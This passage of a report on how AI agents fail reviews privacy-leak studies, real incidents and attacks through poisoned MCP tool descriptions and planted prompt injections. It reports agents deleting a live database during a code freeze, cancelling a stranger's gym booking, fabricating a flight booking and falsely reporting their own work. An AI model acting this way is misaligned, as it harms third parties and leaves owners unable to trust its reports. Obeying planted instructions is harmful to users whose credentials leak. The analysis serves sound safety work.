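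Misreading the task is an error. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper tells the invoice agent to clear the bakery's old invoices. She wants it to mark them as paid, but it deletes them. A colleague would have known that businesses keep their invoices, and the bookkeeper did not think to mention it. Every short request leaves out details like this, and the agent has to fill them in. Misjudging who should receive a document is the same kind of error.

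Models also make errors by inventing facts, which researchers call hallucination. If a customer asks how long she has to return a damaged crate and the prompt contains no returns policy, the model may still write "60 days" because that is a likely continuation of the text. An agent can also put invented facts into its tool calls. Baek and colleagues asked agents to welcome new employees by email, and in a few runs the agents guessed an address instead of looking it up. A message to a guessed address may bounce or reach a stranger.

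An agent has a misaligned aim when it pursues the wrong measure of success. If the wholesaler tells the agent to keep the number of open queries low, the agent may close queries without answering them. The result is useless to the customers, even though every fact the agent relied on is true. Computer scientists call this specification gaming. The owner may have supplied the bad measure, as with the refunding agent in GovTech's example, or the model may have learned it in training, where developers reward outputs that score well.

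An agent that treats a barrier as a problem to solve has a less obvious kind of misaligned aim, because it may be pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Suppose the mail software rejects an attachment under a company rule, and the agent uploads the file to a public website and sends the customer a link. The customer gets the document, as the wholesaler wanted, but the agent has given no weight to the rule. Developers want some of this persistence, since a coding agent that stopped at the first error message would finish very little. A missing file, a full disk and a refused permission all reach the model as a line of text saying that a step failed. The agent should try again after either of the first two, but after a refused permission it should usually ask the owner.

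### Leaks in routine office work

Baek and colleagues at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data when nobody plants instructions for them. Each institute designed six tasks, such as onboarding an employee, answering a customer about a late delivery, booking a flight or writing a help page from internal records. Both institutes then ran all twelve tasks in test environments they had built separately.

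The researchers tested three unnamed models, two of them closed commercial models and one with openly available weights (the numbers that define a trained model). Each model attempted each task ten times in each environment, for a total of 720 runs. The agents used tools through MCP, and the researchers left irrelevant and sensitive material in the files and databases, as a real company would. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs.

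For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria covering correctness and safety. The grading model applied these to the whole record of a run, including the tool calls, because an agent can leak a password in an email and never mention it in its final message. An agent that failed before reaching the risky step got no credit for that step's safety criterion.

The researchers sorted the leaks into five categories, and a single task can involve several of them.

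| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data awareness | The agent does not treat inherently sensitive data as sensitive | It copies a password from a handover file into a welcome email |
| Audience awareness | The agent sends information to the wrong person or channel | It sends internal notes about a possible lawsuit to the company that might be sued |
| Policy compliance | The agent breaks an explicit rule on handling data | It tells a customer who the shop's supplier is |
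| Data minimisation | The agent retrieves or passes on more than the task needs | It writes a summary that includes unnecessary personal details |
| Access-boundary awareness | The agent opens records or systems outside the task | It retrieves files on people whom the request did not concern |

No model completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. The agents met a much higher share of the individual safety criteria, from 80.0% to 100%. A typical failed run therefore had one or two mistakes in otherwise sound work.

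Models that did a task well did not always handle the data safely. In Singapore's runs of the late-delivery task, two models met every correctness criterion but had no fully safe runs. In a Korean task on writing up security weaknesses, all three models met at least 97.1% of the correctness criteria, but only one run in ten was fully safe.

The late-delivery result needs some qualification. Baek and colleagues describe their tasks as non-adversarial, but they instructed the simulated customer to be pushy and to ask for supplier names and prices, which is pressure, if not quite an attack. The security task had no such customer. The danger there was that agents would copy internal addresses and credentials into public reports.

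Results also varied between models and between sets of tasks. In Singapore's environment, the best model met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's tasks, but failed at least one in 22 of its 55 completed runs on Korea's tasks. A company that tested the model only on Singapore's tasks could easily have concluded that it did not leak data.

The percentages are rough, because the simulated users sometimes invented approvals or booking details and the two institutes got different scores from the same models on the same tasks. But the grading seems sound. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The larger limitation is that outsiders cannot tell which products the results apply to or whether newer models do better.

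### The wrong audience and too much detail

In one refund case, an agent wrote down a rule and broke it in the same conversation. A customer wanted her money back for a faulty headset. The shop's database rated her a "critical" risk because of earlier refunds, and the shop's policy was to refer such customers to a supervisor without telling them why. The agent stated this rule in its reasoning and correctly told the customer that a supervisor would review her case. But the same message also included a summary, evidently meant for the supervisor, that listed her risk level, her place on a watchlist and the concerns about her refunds. The agent then recorded that it had not revealed the risk flags to her.

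Every item in that summary was suitable for the supervisor, so the only mistake was sharing it with the wrong audience. The last step makes this worse, because a manager who read only the agent's report would have concluded that the agent had followed the policy.

In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks in a pilot with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging, memory and tools. They had an OpenClaw agent work through 39 sequences of tasks, 240 steps in all, and counted 87 privacy failures. Of these, 67 occurred on steps where the agent completed the task, so a check of task completion alone would have missed them.

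In one of the pilot's sequences, the user asked the agent to schedule a meeting to fire an employee. The agent told that employee that the company was conducting a covert investigation and planned to revoke their credentials. Staab and colleagues say such leaks commonly occur through calendar descriptions and group threads. An agent may write a calendar entry as if it were a note for its user, although everyone invited can read it.

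Sharing excess detail is a different mistake, because the recipient is entitled to some of the material. In another sequence, the user asked the agent to forward logs from a smart building to an outside supplier. The supplier needed the logs, but the agent included biometric data and records of who had entered restricted areas. Baek and colleagues saw the same mistake inside a company, where an agent rightly passed a technical problem to a support engineer but included the customer's private access tokens, which the engineer didn't need.

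A list of forbidden data types would not prevent either mistake, because whether a disclosure is proper depends on who receives the information and why. Staab and colleagues rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It describes each flow of information by the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. A flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting in which the information arose. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor for treatment, but not with the patient's employer. An agent can also leak a fact without stating it, by giving a recipient enough context to work it out.

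After the pilot, the researchers built a larger test, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. For every sensitive fact, they listed the people allowed to know it. Six models kept to these lists on 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but got through only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a leak. The drop is roughly what the earlier arithmetic for repeated attacks on a filter predicts, although here the repetition comes from a user's ordinary week of work. A sequence has about six tasks, so a pass rate of 89.5% per task gives 0.895⁶, or about 51%, for the whole sequence, and a rate of 68.1% gives about 10%.

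These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because Staab and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder, for example by placing protected facts next to the ones the agent needed, or inside messages it had to forward. Language models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results.

In the same test, a prompt telling the agent to respect privacy changed the pass rate per task by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. PrivacyFlow, the researchers' own defence, requires the model to plan before it acts. The model has to trace where each piece of information came from, predict what the recipient could infer from it, and then remove the information, block the action or ask the user. This raised the share of sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. The models could evidently judge fairly well what to share with whom when a procedure required it,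 but often failed to do so otherwise. With PrivacyFlow, users have to answer more of the agent's questions.

### A deleted database and a cancelled booking

Agents have also exceeded their permissions outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming projects, and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the database.

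The agent made up its false statement about the rollback, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. The deletion is harder to classify. If the agent was trying to repair a fault that did not exist, it was mistaken about the state of the database. But it also had an explicit order to change nothing, which suggests that it treated the freeze as an obstacle. The agent's software account could delete the data throughout, and Lemkin had withdrawn permission to do so only in words. The case is therefore privilege escalation in the broad sense. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

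A smaller case drew more attention in August 2026. Andrew Bird, an AI technologist in Melbourne, had asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes that tended to fill up. According to Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, the incident happened in April but became widely known only when ABC News in Australia reported it four months later.

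The agent first found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed, because the booking system did not enforce the limit shown on the gym's website. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent sent the system a request to cancel the first person's reservation. The system did not check who was asking, and the cancellation went through. The agent told Bird that it had "tested" the weakness and that he was now third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, which it could not do, and then had it write a report to warn the gym. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* wrongly puts Bird first on the list.

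The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, cited the case as an example of goal misalignment and linked it to specification gaming. Bird's request also played a part, because he could move up the queue only if someone ahead dropped out or lost their place, which the agent could not bring about fairly on its own. However, he had asked whether it was possible, and the agent answered by doing it. It could have answered without harming anyone by telling him about the missing check and stopping there.

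The story rests largely on Bird's own account. He has deleted his blog post about it and declined to be interviewed by the BBC. The harm was slight, since one person lost a place on a waiting list. Security specialists took notice because of how it happened. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, writes that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks. Tidy reports the incident alongside admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had attacked private companies' systems during tests.

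Such cases may also become more common as models improve. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) quotes Bird's post, in which he writes that a model that gets better at tracing logic and testing hypotheses also gets better at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, developers cannot make an agent better at writing software without also making it better at finding a missing check. Whether the agent then uses the missing check depends on how it treats barriers.

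In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says agents go "rogue" when they take actions their instructions do not explicitly set out. That definition is too broad to identify misbehaviour, because people use agents to avoid setting out every step. Bird did not tell the agent which web addresses to request either, but nobody would object to it requesting them. The cancellation was wrong because it took something from a third person whom Bird had no right to displace.

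### An invented policy

Misinformation from an agent does harm when people act on it. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that using it on a second computer logged them out of the first. One of them emailed the company's support address, and an AI agent signing as "Sam" replied, falsely, that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The user posted this on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions, because many programmers work on several machines.

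Cursor had no such policy. Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised on Reddit and explained that an AI support system had written the reply. A recent change to how Cursor handled logins had caused the problem. The company refunded the user and began to label support emails written by AI.

The support system had the customer's question but apparently no information that explained the logouts, and it invented a policy that sounded plausible for a software company. It leaked nothing and did not exceed its permissions. The reply did damage because it came from the company's official address under what looked like a person's name, which gave customers good reason to believe it. If the policy had existed, the reply would have been accurate and helpful, so the failure was an error rather than a misaligned aim.

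An agent with more tools can act on events it has made up. In the flight-booking task, Baek and colleagues observed an agent that clicked the "Pay" button and reported seeing a payment confirmation, although the browser still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, described a reservation page that had not appeared, and added two flights to the user's calendar with a reservation number. It then told the user the booking was complete. A real traveller who trusted the calendar would have gone to the airport without a ticket.

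Another agent in the same task failed to open the booking site, noted that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up the reservation. This case is weaker evidence about real deployments, because the agent might have behaved differently if its surroundings had not looked like a test. Agents rarely made such remarks explicitly, and did so only in the flight task.

### Two weeks with agents on a live server

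Most safety tests give an agent a fixed task and stop when it finishes. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead kept six OpenClaw agents running for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner, other researchers and sometimes other agents could write to it. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit the files that contained their own instructions.

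In one experiment, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash mentioned to others that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but after she pressed it, it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, she did, and it wiped its email set-up. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

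The reset did not delete the secret. It erased only the set-up on Ash's own machine, and the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash nevertheless reported that it had deleted the secret, and the next day it described the incident in a public post. Ash had asked for confirmation before taking this drastic step, but from the person who wanted it taken rather than from the owner, who would bear the loss.

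Other agents gave information to people who simply asked for it. A researcher with no authority over Ash claimed to be short of time and requested a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. The agent Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in one of its owner's emails, but when the same researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis supplied the number along with bank and medical details.

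Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to an ability the agents lacked. They use a scale of autonomy on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined tasks by itself, and a level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. They place their agents at level 2, although the agents had powers over their machines that required at least level 3.

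The study has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often. They gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company would, and the software was at an early stage and often failed to start scheduled tasks. A person's message prompted most of the agents' actions. Some of the attacks also failed, including one in which the agents refused to help forge an email.

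The study is also awkward evidence for the view that misconduct matters more than attack, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble. Someone who regards attackers as the main danger could cite nearly all of these cases as evidence. Yet in the cases of Ash and Jarvis, the researchers used no hidden text or technical tricks. They made requests in plain language under their own names, and the agents failed to tell whose wishes counted, which ordinary work also requires. A well-meaning colleague with an unreasonable request could have produced much the same result.

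### The objection that misbehaviour is ordinary software error

One possible objection to the word "misbehaviour" is that it describes a software fault as if it were the conduct of a person or animal. Each of the cases above has an engineering explanation. IBTimes UK attributes the weakness to the gym's booking software, not the AI. Replit let a coding agent write to a live database. Cursor sent customers text that no employee had read. On this view, describing an agent as misbehaving draws attention away from the people who built and connected these systems.

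The agents' own language adds to the confusion. After deleting the database, Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model trained on human writing will produce a human-sounding explanation when asked, but the explanation is not evidence of what caused the deletion. Shapira and colleagues say they use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, and reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions. They do not always keep to this, and elsewhere attribute Ash's conduct to its "virtuous self-perception".

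The choice of words can also matter in law. IBTimes UK lists three Australian computer offences that might cover the gym case, all of which require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird had only asked for a better place in a queue. Saying that the agent knew it was unauthorised does not help a prosecutor, because an agent is not a person and cannot be charged.

These points are good reasons to choose words carefully, but they do not remove the distinction. Calling a failure agent misbehaviour identifies where it started and requires no claim about intentions or feelings. When a conventional program fails, a programmer can usually find the instruction responsible and correct it. But no programmer wrote an instruction to cancel a stranger's gym reservation. The model generated that step while working on Bird's request, and a conventional booking program would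 not have exploited the missing check.

The difference affects the repair. If the gym adds the missing check, its members are safe from this trick, but Bird's agent remains just as likely to try something similar on a restaurant's website. The agent's developers also can't look for a single faulty line. In the Korean security task, the same model with the same tools and instructions handled the data safely in one run and leaked it in the other nine, so developers have to measure how often an agent fails and try to reduce the rate. They also need a separate record of its tool calls, because the agent's own account of its work may be false, as it was in the refund case. The ARC framework's term "agent failure" draws the same distinction and is less likely to imply blame.

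## The view that faulty tools and loose permissions are the main danger

Engineers who see tools and permissions as the main danger argue that many "AI incidents" are ordinary software failures involving an agent. Programs had more access than they needed long before language models existed, as the Tymshare compiler shows. On this view, agents mostly make such faults cause harm sooner. A person whose account has too much access may work for years without running the one command that does damage, while an agent may run hundreds of commands in a day and try another route whenever one fails.

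Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop this view most fully in *Clawed and Dangerous*. They reviewed 50 papers on agents and the engineering behind them, and concluded that the decisive safeguards lie in the software around the model. They accept that nobody can fully predict a model's plans, and compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose authority should be limited and whose mistakes should be recoverable. The research they reviewed concentrates on attacks (11 papers), defences (12) and benchmarks (10), with only three audits and two papers on running agents in practice. Most of the 50 papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, so the conclusion rests partly on provisional work.

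The view covers four kinds of malfunction. A tool can return wrong or outdated results without reporting an error, or it can fail to check who is asking. A credential can permit more than the task needs. A tool can also be malicious or compromised by an attacker. The ARC framework classifies permissions as part of a system's design, separately from its tools, but a company repairs either one by changing its software and settings, not the model.

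### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, stopped working for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to a summary of the newspaper's account by The Decoder, an AI news site, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by a seller of access-control software, reports that Kiro had broader permissions than expected and that no colleague had approved its changes.

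Amazon rejected this account in a public statement and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was in a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to work in a system. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

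The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon's statement does not mention a deletion, so it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to carry one out. Amazon explains why the role permitted the damage, while the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did with that permission. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but says that no person made it in this case.

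Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to repair a test system, which can be down for an hour without harm, but it causes an outage in a live system. The best argument for Amazon's explanation is that Kiro's decision would have been harmless if its role had covered only test systems. However, it was a bad decision for a live service, and a careful engineer with the same role would probably have looked for a repair that kept the service running. The outage required both the role and the decision, so Amazon goes too far in saying that the cause was "not AI".

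Neither account comes from a neutral party. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Gizmodo, has urged its employees to use it over rival products. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources inside the company, as TechTarget notes. The accounts also disagree about whether there was a second outage. The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding agent, and that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

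### Tools that fail silently

A tool that reports an error at least gives the model a reason to stop or try again. A tool fails silently when it returns output that looks normal but is wrong, incomplete or out of date.

Suppose the bakery Hale & Sons asks a wholesaler's agent whether it owes any money. The agent calls a lookup tool, which searches for unpaid invoices and returns an empty list. That is the correct result if the bakery has paid everything. But the tool also returns an empty list if last night's import of new invoices failed, or if the connecting software timed out waiting for the database and didn't report the error. In all three cases, the model receives the same empty list and writes, "You have no outstanding invoices."

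That sentence goes beyond the tool's result, which was only that one search found nothing. The agent could more accurately write "I found no unpaid invoices in our records as of this morning", but only if the tool reports when the records were last updated. An empty result thus becomes misinformation without the model inventing anything. The bakery relies on the answer, misses a payment and loses its credit with the wholesaler.

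Stale data causes similar trouble because it was once correct. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had a run of outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from the checkout, their accounts and product prices for six hours. Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes Amazon as calling the tool "an agent".

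No attacker edited the wiki. The AI tool may have read the old page correctly and still given advice that was wrong for the present system. Once the tool had turned the page into advice, the engineer could easily have missed how old the page was. The tool did not make the change itself, so this is a case of misinformation that took effect through a person.

Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let an engineer's error spread further than they should have. It gave a similar explanation for the Kiro outage, and there is again a competing account. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. She also cites a note to staff, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said that safeguards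 for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools and says that AI-written code caused none of the outages.

Treadwell's note suggests that at least one senior manager saw the use of AI tools as a risk that needed its own controls. That is some evidence against the claim that AI was irrelevant, though it does not prove that AI tools caused the other incidents.

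### Errors across many calls

A small rate of silent error matters more when an agent makes many calls. Suppose, for illustration, that each call has a 1% chance of a silent error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one silent error in *n* calls is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 calls and 95% for 300. To keep it below 5% over 50 calls, the tools would need an error rate of about 0.1% per call. Real rates will differ from one tool to another.

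The formula for the chance of at least one error holds even when errors lead to more errors, as long as each call has a 1% chance of going wrong when every earlier call was sound. Errors after the first don't change that chance, but they can add to the damage. If the tenth call returns the wrong customer number, the next forty may all concern the wrong customer. Each of those calls can return an accurate record, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

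Independence fails in a different way when many calls depend on the same source. Suppose all 50 calls read one database, and its nightly update fails one night in a hundred. After a failed update, all 50 results are out of date. The chance of at least one error in a task is now 1% instead of 39%, but the average number of bad results per task is still 0.5. Because the stale results agree with each other, an agent can't detect the problem by comparing them or repeating the query.

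Agents can also make their own tools fail more often. Khoo and colleagues, who developed the ARC framework, give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries. When the database slows down, the agent retries, which slows it further and makes later calls more likely to fail. They class this as agent failure, although someone looking only at the database would see a tool that had stopped responding.

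The calculation doesn't measure how much an error matters. A wrong account number in a payment is harmful, unlike a wrong telephone number in a record that the agent never uses. A person doing the same 50 lookups would also face the 39% chance of an error. But the person would take most of a day and might remember that the bakery had an unpaid bill, while the agent can finish in minutes and has only the information in its prompt.

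### Tools that do not check who is asking

Before a program acts on a request, it should check who is making the request (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to have what they are asking for (authorisation). The badly built tools that Khoo and colleagues warn about skip part of these checks, so they rely on the agent to ask only for appropriate things.

Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses. The tool takes a customer number and a new address, and signs in to the database with the agent's account, which can edit every record. The database accepts the account and makes the change. Neither the tool nor the database checks whether the person writing to the agent is the customer with that number. Anyone who knows the bakery's customer number, which is printed on every invoice, can have its flour delivered elsewhere.

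This is privilege escalation in the narrow sense, because someone who had permission only to ask questions can change another customer's record. It requires no hidden text and no flaw in the model. A customer could change someone else's record by accident if they mistyped their own number. The Melbourne gym's booking system had the same gap.

An ordinary website avoids the problem by recording the customer's identity at sign-in and attaching it to every later request, where the customer cannot edit it. An agent's tool can work the same way if the harness supplies the identity. If the tool instead lets the model fill in the customer number, that number is just generated text, which the model may have copied from an email, a stranger's claim or the wrong line of a table.

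A system that serves many companies must also keep each company's data separate. Asana, which makes project management software, ran an MCP server, a program through which customers' agents could read and update their projects. On 4 June 2025, it found a bug in the server and took the server offline. Asana warned customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts "to other Asana MCP users", according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025).

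According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task and project details, team information, comments and uploaded files, but the exposure was limited to what an MCP user's permissions allowed. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure lasted about a month. No outside attack caused it. Companies could have seen one another's data, but Oso's list records no confirmed exploitation.

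The Asana fault is close to a pure example of tool malfunction. A user could ask an agent about their own projects, the agent could make a proper request, and the server could still return another company's information. Better judgement in the model would not have fixed the bug. The case also shows why connecting agents even to well-established software creates new risks. The MCP server was another way to reach data that Asana's main product already held, and its programmers had to keep customers' data separate there too.

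### Credentials that permit too much

Asana's server exposed data through a bug, but a credential can cause a leak even when all the software works as designed, because anyone who holds it gets every permission attached to it. The largest case of this kind involving an agent began with Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies use to talk to visitors on their websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases so that it could use their sales records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, and Drift held all the tokens.

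The thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to SecurityWeek, which relied on Salesloft's description of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. During that time, the thief downloaded material from Salesloft's code and added a guest user. The thief then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift.

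From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief first counted the records of each type, then downloaded details of users, accounts, sales and support cases, and searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Support cases are a good place to look because people often paste credentials into them when asking for help. A token for reading sales records could therefore lead to access to other systems.

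Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. A week later, Google's investigators found that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen and colleagues stress that the theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's own platform, which received valid tokens and answered the thief's queries.

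This was a real theft, unlike the demonstrations against Copilot and Agentforce, and the thief did not deceive a model or even need to send Drift a message. It is good evidence that a company can lose data through an agent's credentials while the agent itself does nothing wrong. It is weaker evidence about agents in particular, since a conventional program for collecting customer enquiries would have held similar tokens. People who regard attackers as the main danger can also cite the case, because an attacker carried it out. ARC would class it as a malfunction, like the break-in at the sign-in service.

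In other cases, a broad credential lets a small manipulation cause a large loss. Oso describes a demonstration against Supabase, which hosts databases. An agent had connected to a database through MCP with a key called "service_role". Researchers planted instructions in text that users had submitted, and the agent ran their queries with that key. Because the key could read every table, the attack exposed the whole database instead of a single table. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a programmer asks an agent to update some documentation. A planted comment causes it to send the programmer's cloud credentials to a stranger and delete the project's history. The agent needed neither power to update documentation, but it had both because it ran with all the programmer's rights. The logs would contain only permitted tool calls.

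Readers could conclude too much from such examples, because every harmful action requires some credential that permits it, and almost any incident can therefore be described afterwards as a failure of access control. The useful test is whether the permission was excessive for the task before anything went wrong. The documentation agent clearly did not need to be able to read cloud credentials. But an invoice agent has to be able to send invoices, so if it sends one to the wrong customer, blaming loose permissions would mislabel the agent's mistake. Khoo and colleagues seem to accept this limit, since they attribute the deletion of database tables to agent failure or external manipulation and do not list tool malfunction as a cause.

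### MCP and poisoned tool descriptions

MCP made it much easier to give an agent new tools. Without a common standard, a developer had to write a separate connection between each agent and each service. With MCP, the maker of a service writes one program, the MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can use it. When the harness connects, it requests a list of what the server offers, which can include tools, resources such as files, and ready-made prompts. The harness then adds the tools and their descriptions to the model's prompt.

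Chen and colleagues argue that this makes choosing tools a supply-chain problem, meaning that an agent's safety now depends on suppliers its user may know nothing about. Public registries contain tens of thousands of MCP servers. In the 2026 revision of its taxonomy, Microsoft counted 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025. That figure depends on how hard researchers looked as well as how flawed the software was, and it does not measure how many thefts occurred.

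A supplier can harm an agent through a poisoned tool description, which contains harmful instructions but requires no malicious code. The model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so anyone who writes one can influence the model's behaviour. Suppose the wholesaler adds a tool from a public registry that converts pounds to euros. Its description includes an instruction to first read the file of saved passwords and put the contents in a field called "reference". The tool converts the money correctly, but each time the agent uses it, the server's owner may receive the passwords along with the amount.

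The attack resembles prompt injection through emails and web pages, but the text is harder to dismiss. A tool description, unlike a stranger's email, is supposed to tell the model how to use the tool, and may legitimately include instructions such as "Always supply the date in this format". The harness also loads descriptions at the start, before the model reads any emails, and users may see only a tool's name, such as "Currency converter", and never read its description.

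Microsoft identifies a more troublesome version, in which one server's text changes how the agent uses another server's tools. The converter's description might state that all outgoing emails must be copied to a certain address "for compliance". The agent could then leak mail through the wholesaler's email tool, even though that tool is sound and the agent never uses the converter. Chen and colleagues also warn that the text a server supplies can change, so a description that was harmless when the user approved it may later become harmful.

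According to Microsoft, tool poisoning was once a theoretical risk but can now be used to attack live systems. Conventional attacks on software suppliers insert harmful code, which security programs look for. A poisoned tool description can leave every program file unchanged, so Microsoft advises organisations to treat descriptions as code.

The supplier manipulates the agent through a tool, so the attack fits two of the three failure modes, manipulation and faulty tools. Chen and colleagues classify it as supply-chain compromise, which they note may lead to prompt injection and then to privilege escalation.

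### OpenClaw's plugins

OpenClaw, the free agent software used in several of the experiments on misbehaviour, is an example of tools spreading faster than anyone can check them. It appeared in January 2026, and Microsoft reports that people created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. Users can extend it with plugins called skills, which they download from a public marketplace.

Soon after OpenClaw launched, an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. One allowed an attacker to run commands on a user's computer after a single click. In the first week, more than 1,800 copies reachable from the internet were leaking passwords and access keys. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole users' credentials.

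These figures cover three different problems. The vulnerabilities were mistakes in OpenClaw's own code. The leaking copies exposed credentials to the internet, whether or not a model did anything wrong. Criminals or other hostile developers made the malicious plugins and distributed them through a marketplace that accepted them. Only the plugins fit the idea of a poisoned tool, though a program that steals passwords while pretending to trade currencies is an old kind of fraud.

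Agents increase how much a malicious plugin can reach. People give OpenClaw access to their messages, files and online accounts because it is of little use without them. A plugin that runs with the same access can take all of these, while a malicious game on a well-protected phone might reach only its own files. Microsoft does not name the audit or report how many people installed the malicious plugins, so its figures show that the danger was widespread but do not measure the damage.

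### Whether a sound agent would notice

Someone who considers the agent's own conduct the main danger can object that tools will always fail now and then, so what matters is whether the agent pays attention to their results. On this view, a sound agent would notice the bakery's name on the invoices that the broken lookup tool returned for Peter Hahn.

The objection is right when a tool's result contains evidence of the fault, and it is even stronger when the failure is explicit. In Baek and colleagues' flight-booking task, an agent could not open the booking site and made up a reservation. Repairing the site would have hidden the agent's weakness without fixing it.

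But some faults leave no evidence in the result. Last month's price looks like today's, and an empty list looks the same whether the bakery has paid or the import has failed. A better model cannot recover information that the tool never supplied. It could check a second source, but in a small company both sources may draw on the same database. The Amazon engineer who followed the outdated advice had the same difficulty.

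Catching some of the errors still helps. If the agent in the earlier calculation catches half of the silent errors, the rate of uncaught errors per call falls to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one survives 50 calls falls from 39% to about 22%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance is about 5%. These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to catch any error, which is optimistic, since the errors it misses will tend to be the ones that look most like correct results. An agent that doubts everything also wastes time repeating queries or asking its owner whether ordinary invoices are genuine.

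Tool designers can help an attentive agent notice problems by returning an error when a search fails, showing when each record was last updated and naming the customer each document belongs to. If the agent ignored those details in its prompt, the mistake would be its own. These changes would not have helped in the Drift theft, because the thief queried Salesforce directly and no agent saw the results.

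## Which failure mode does the most harm

If one failure mode has done most of the harm so far, records of past incidents should show it. Two catalogues published in 2026 cover agent incidents specifically. Both show few known victims of the attacks that researchers demonstrate, but they differ on how much of the actual harm attackers have caused.

### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

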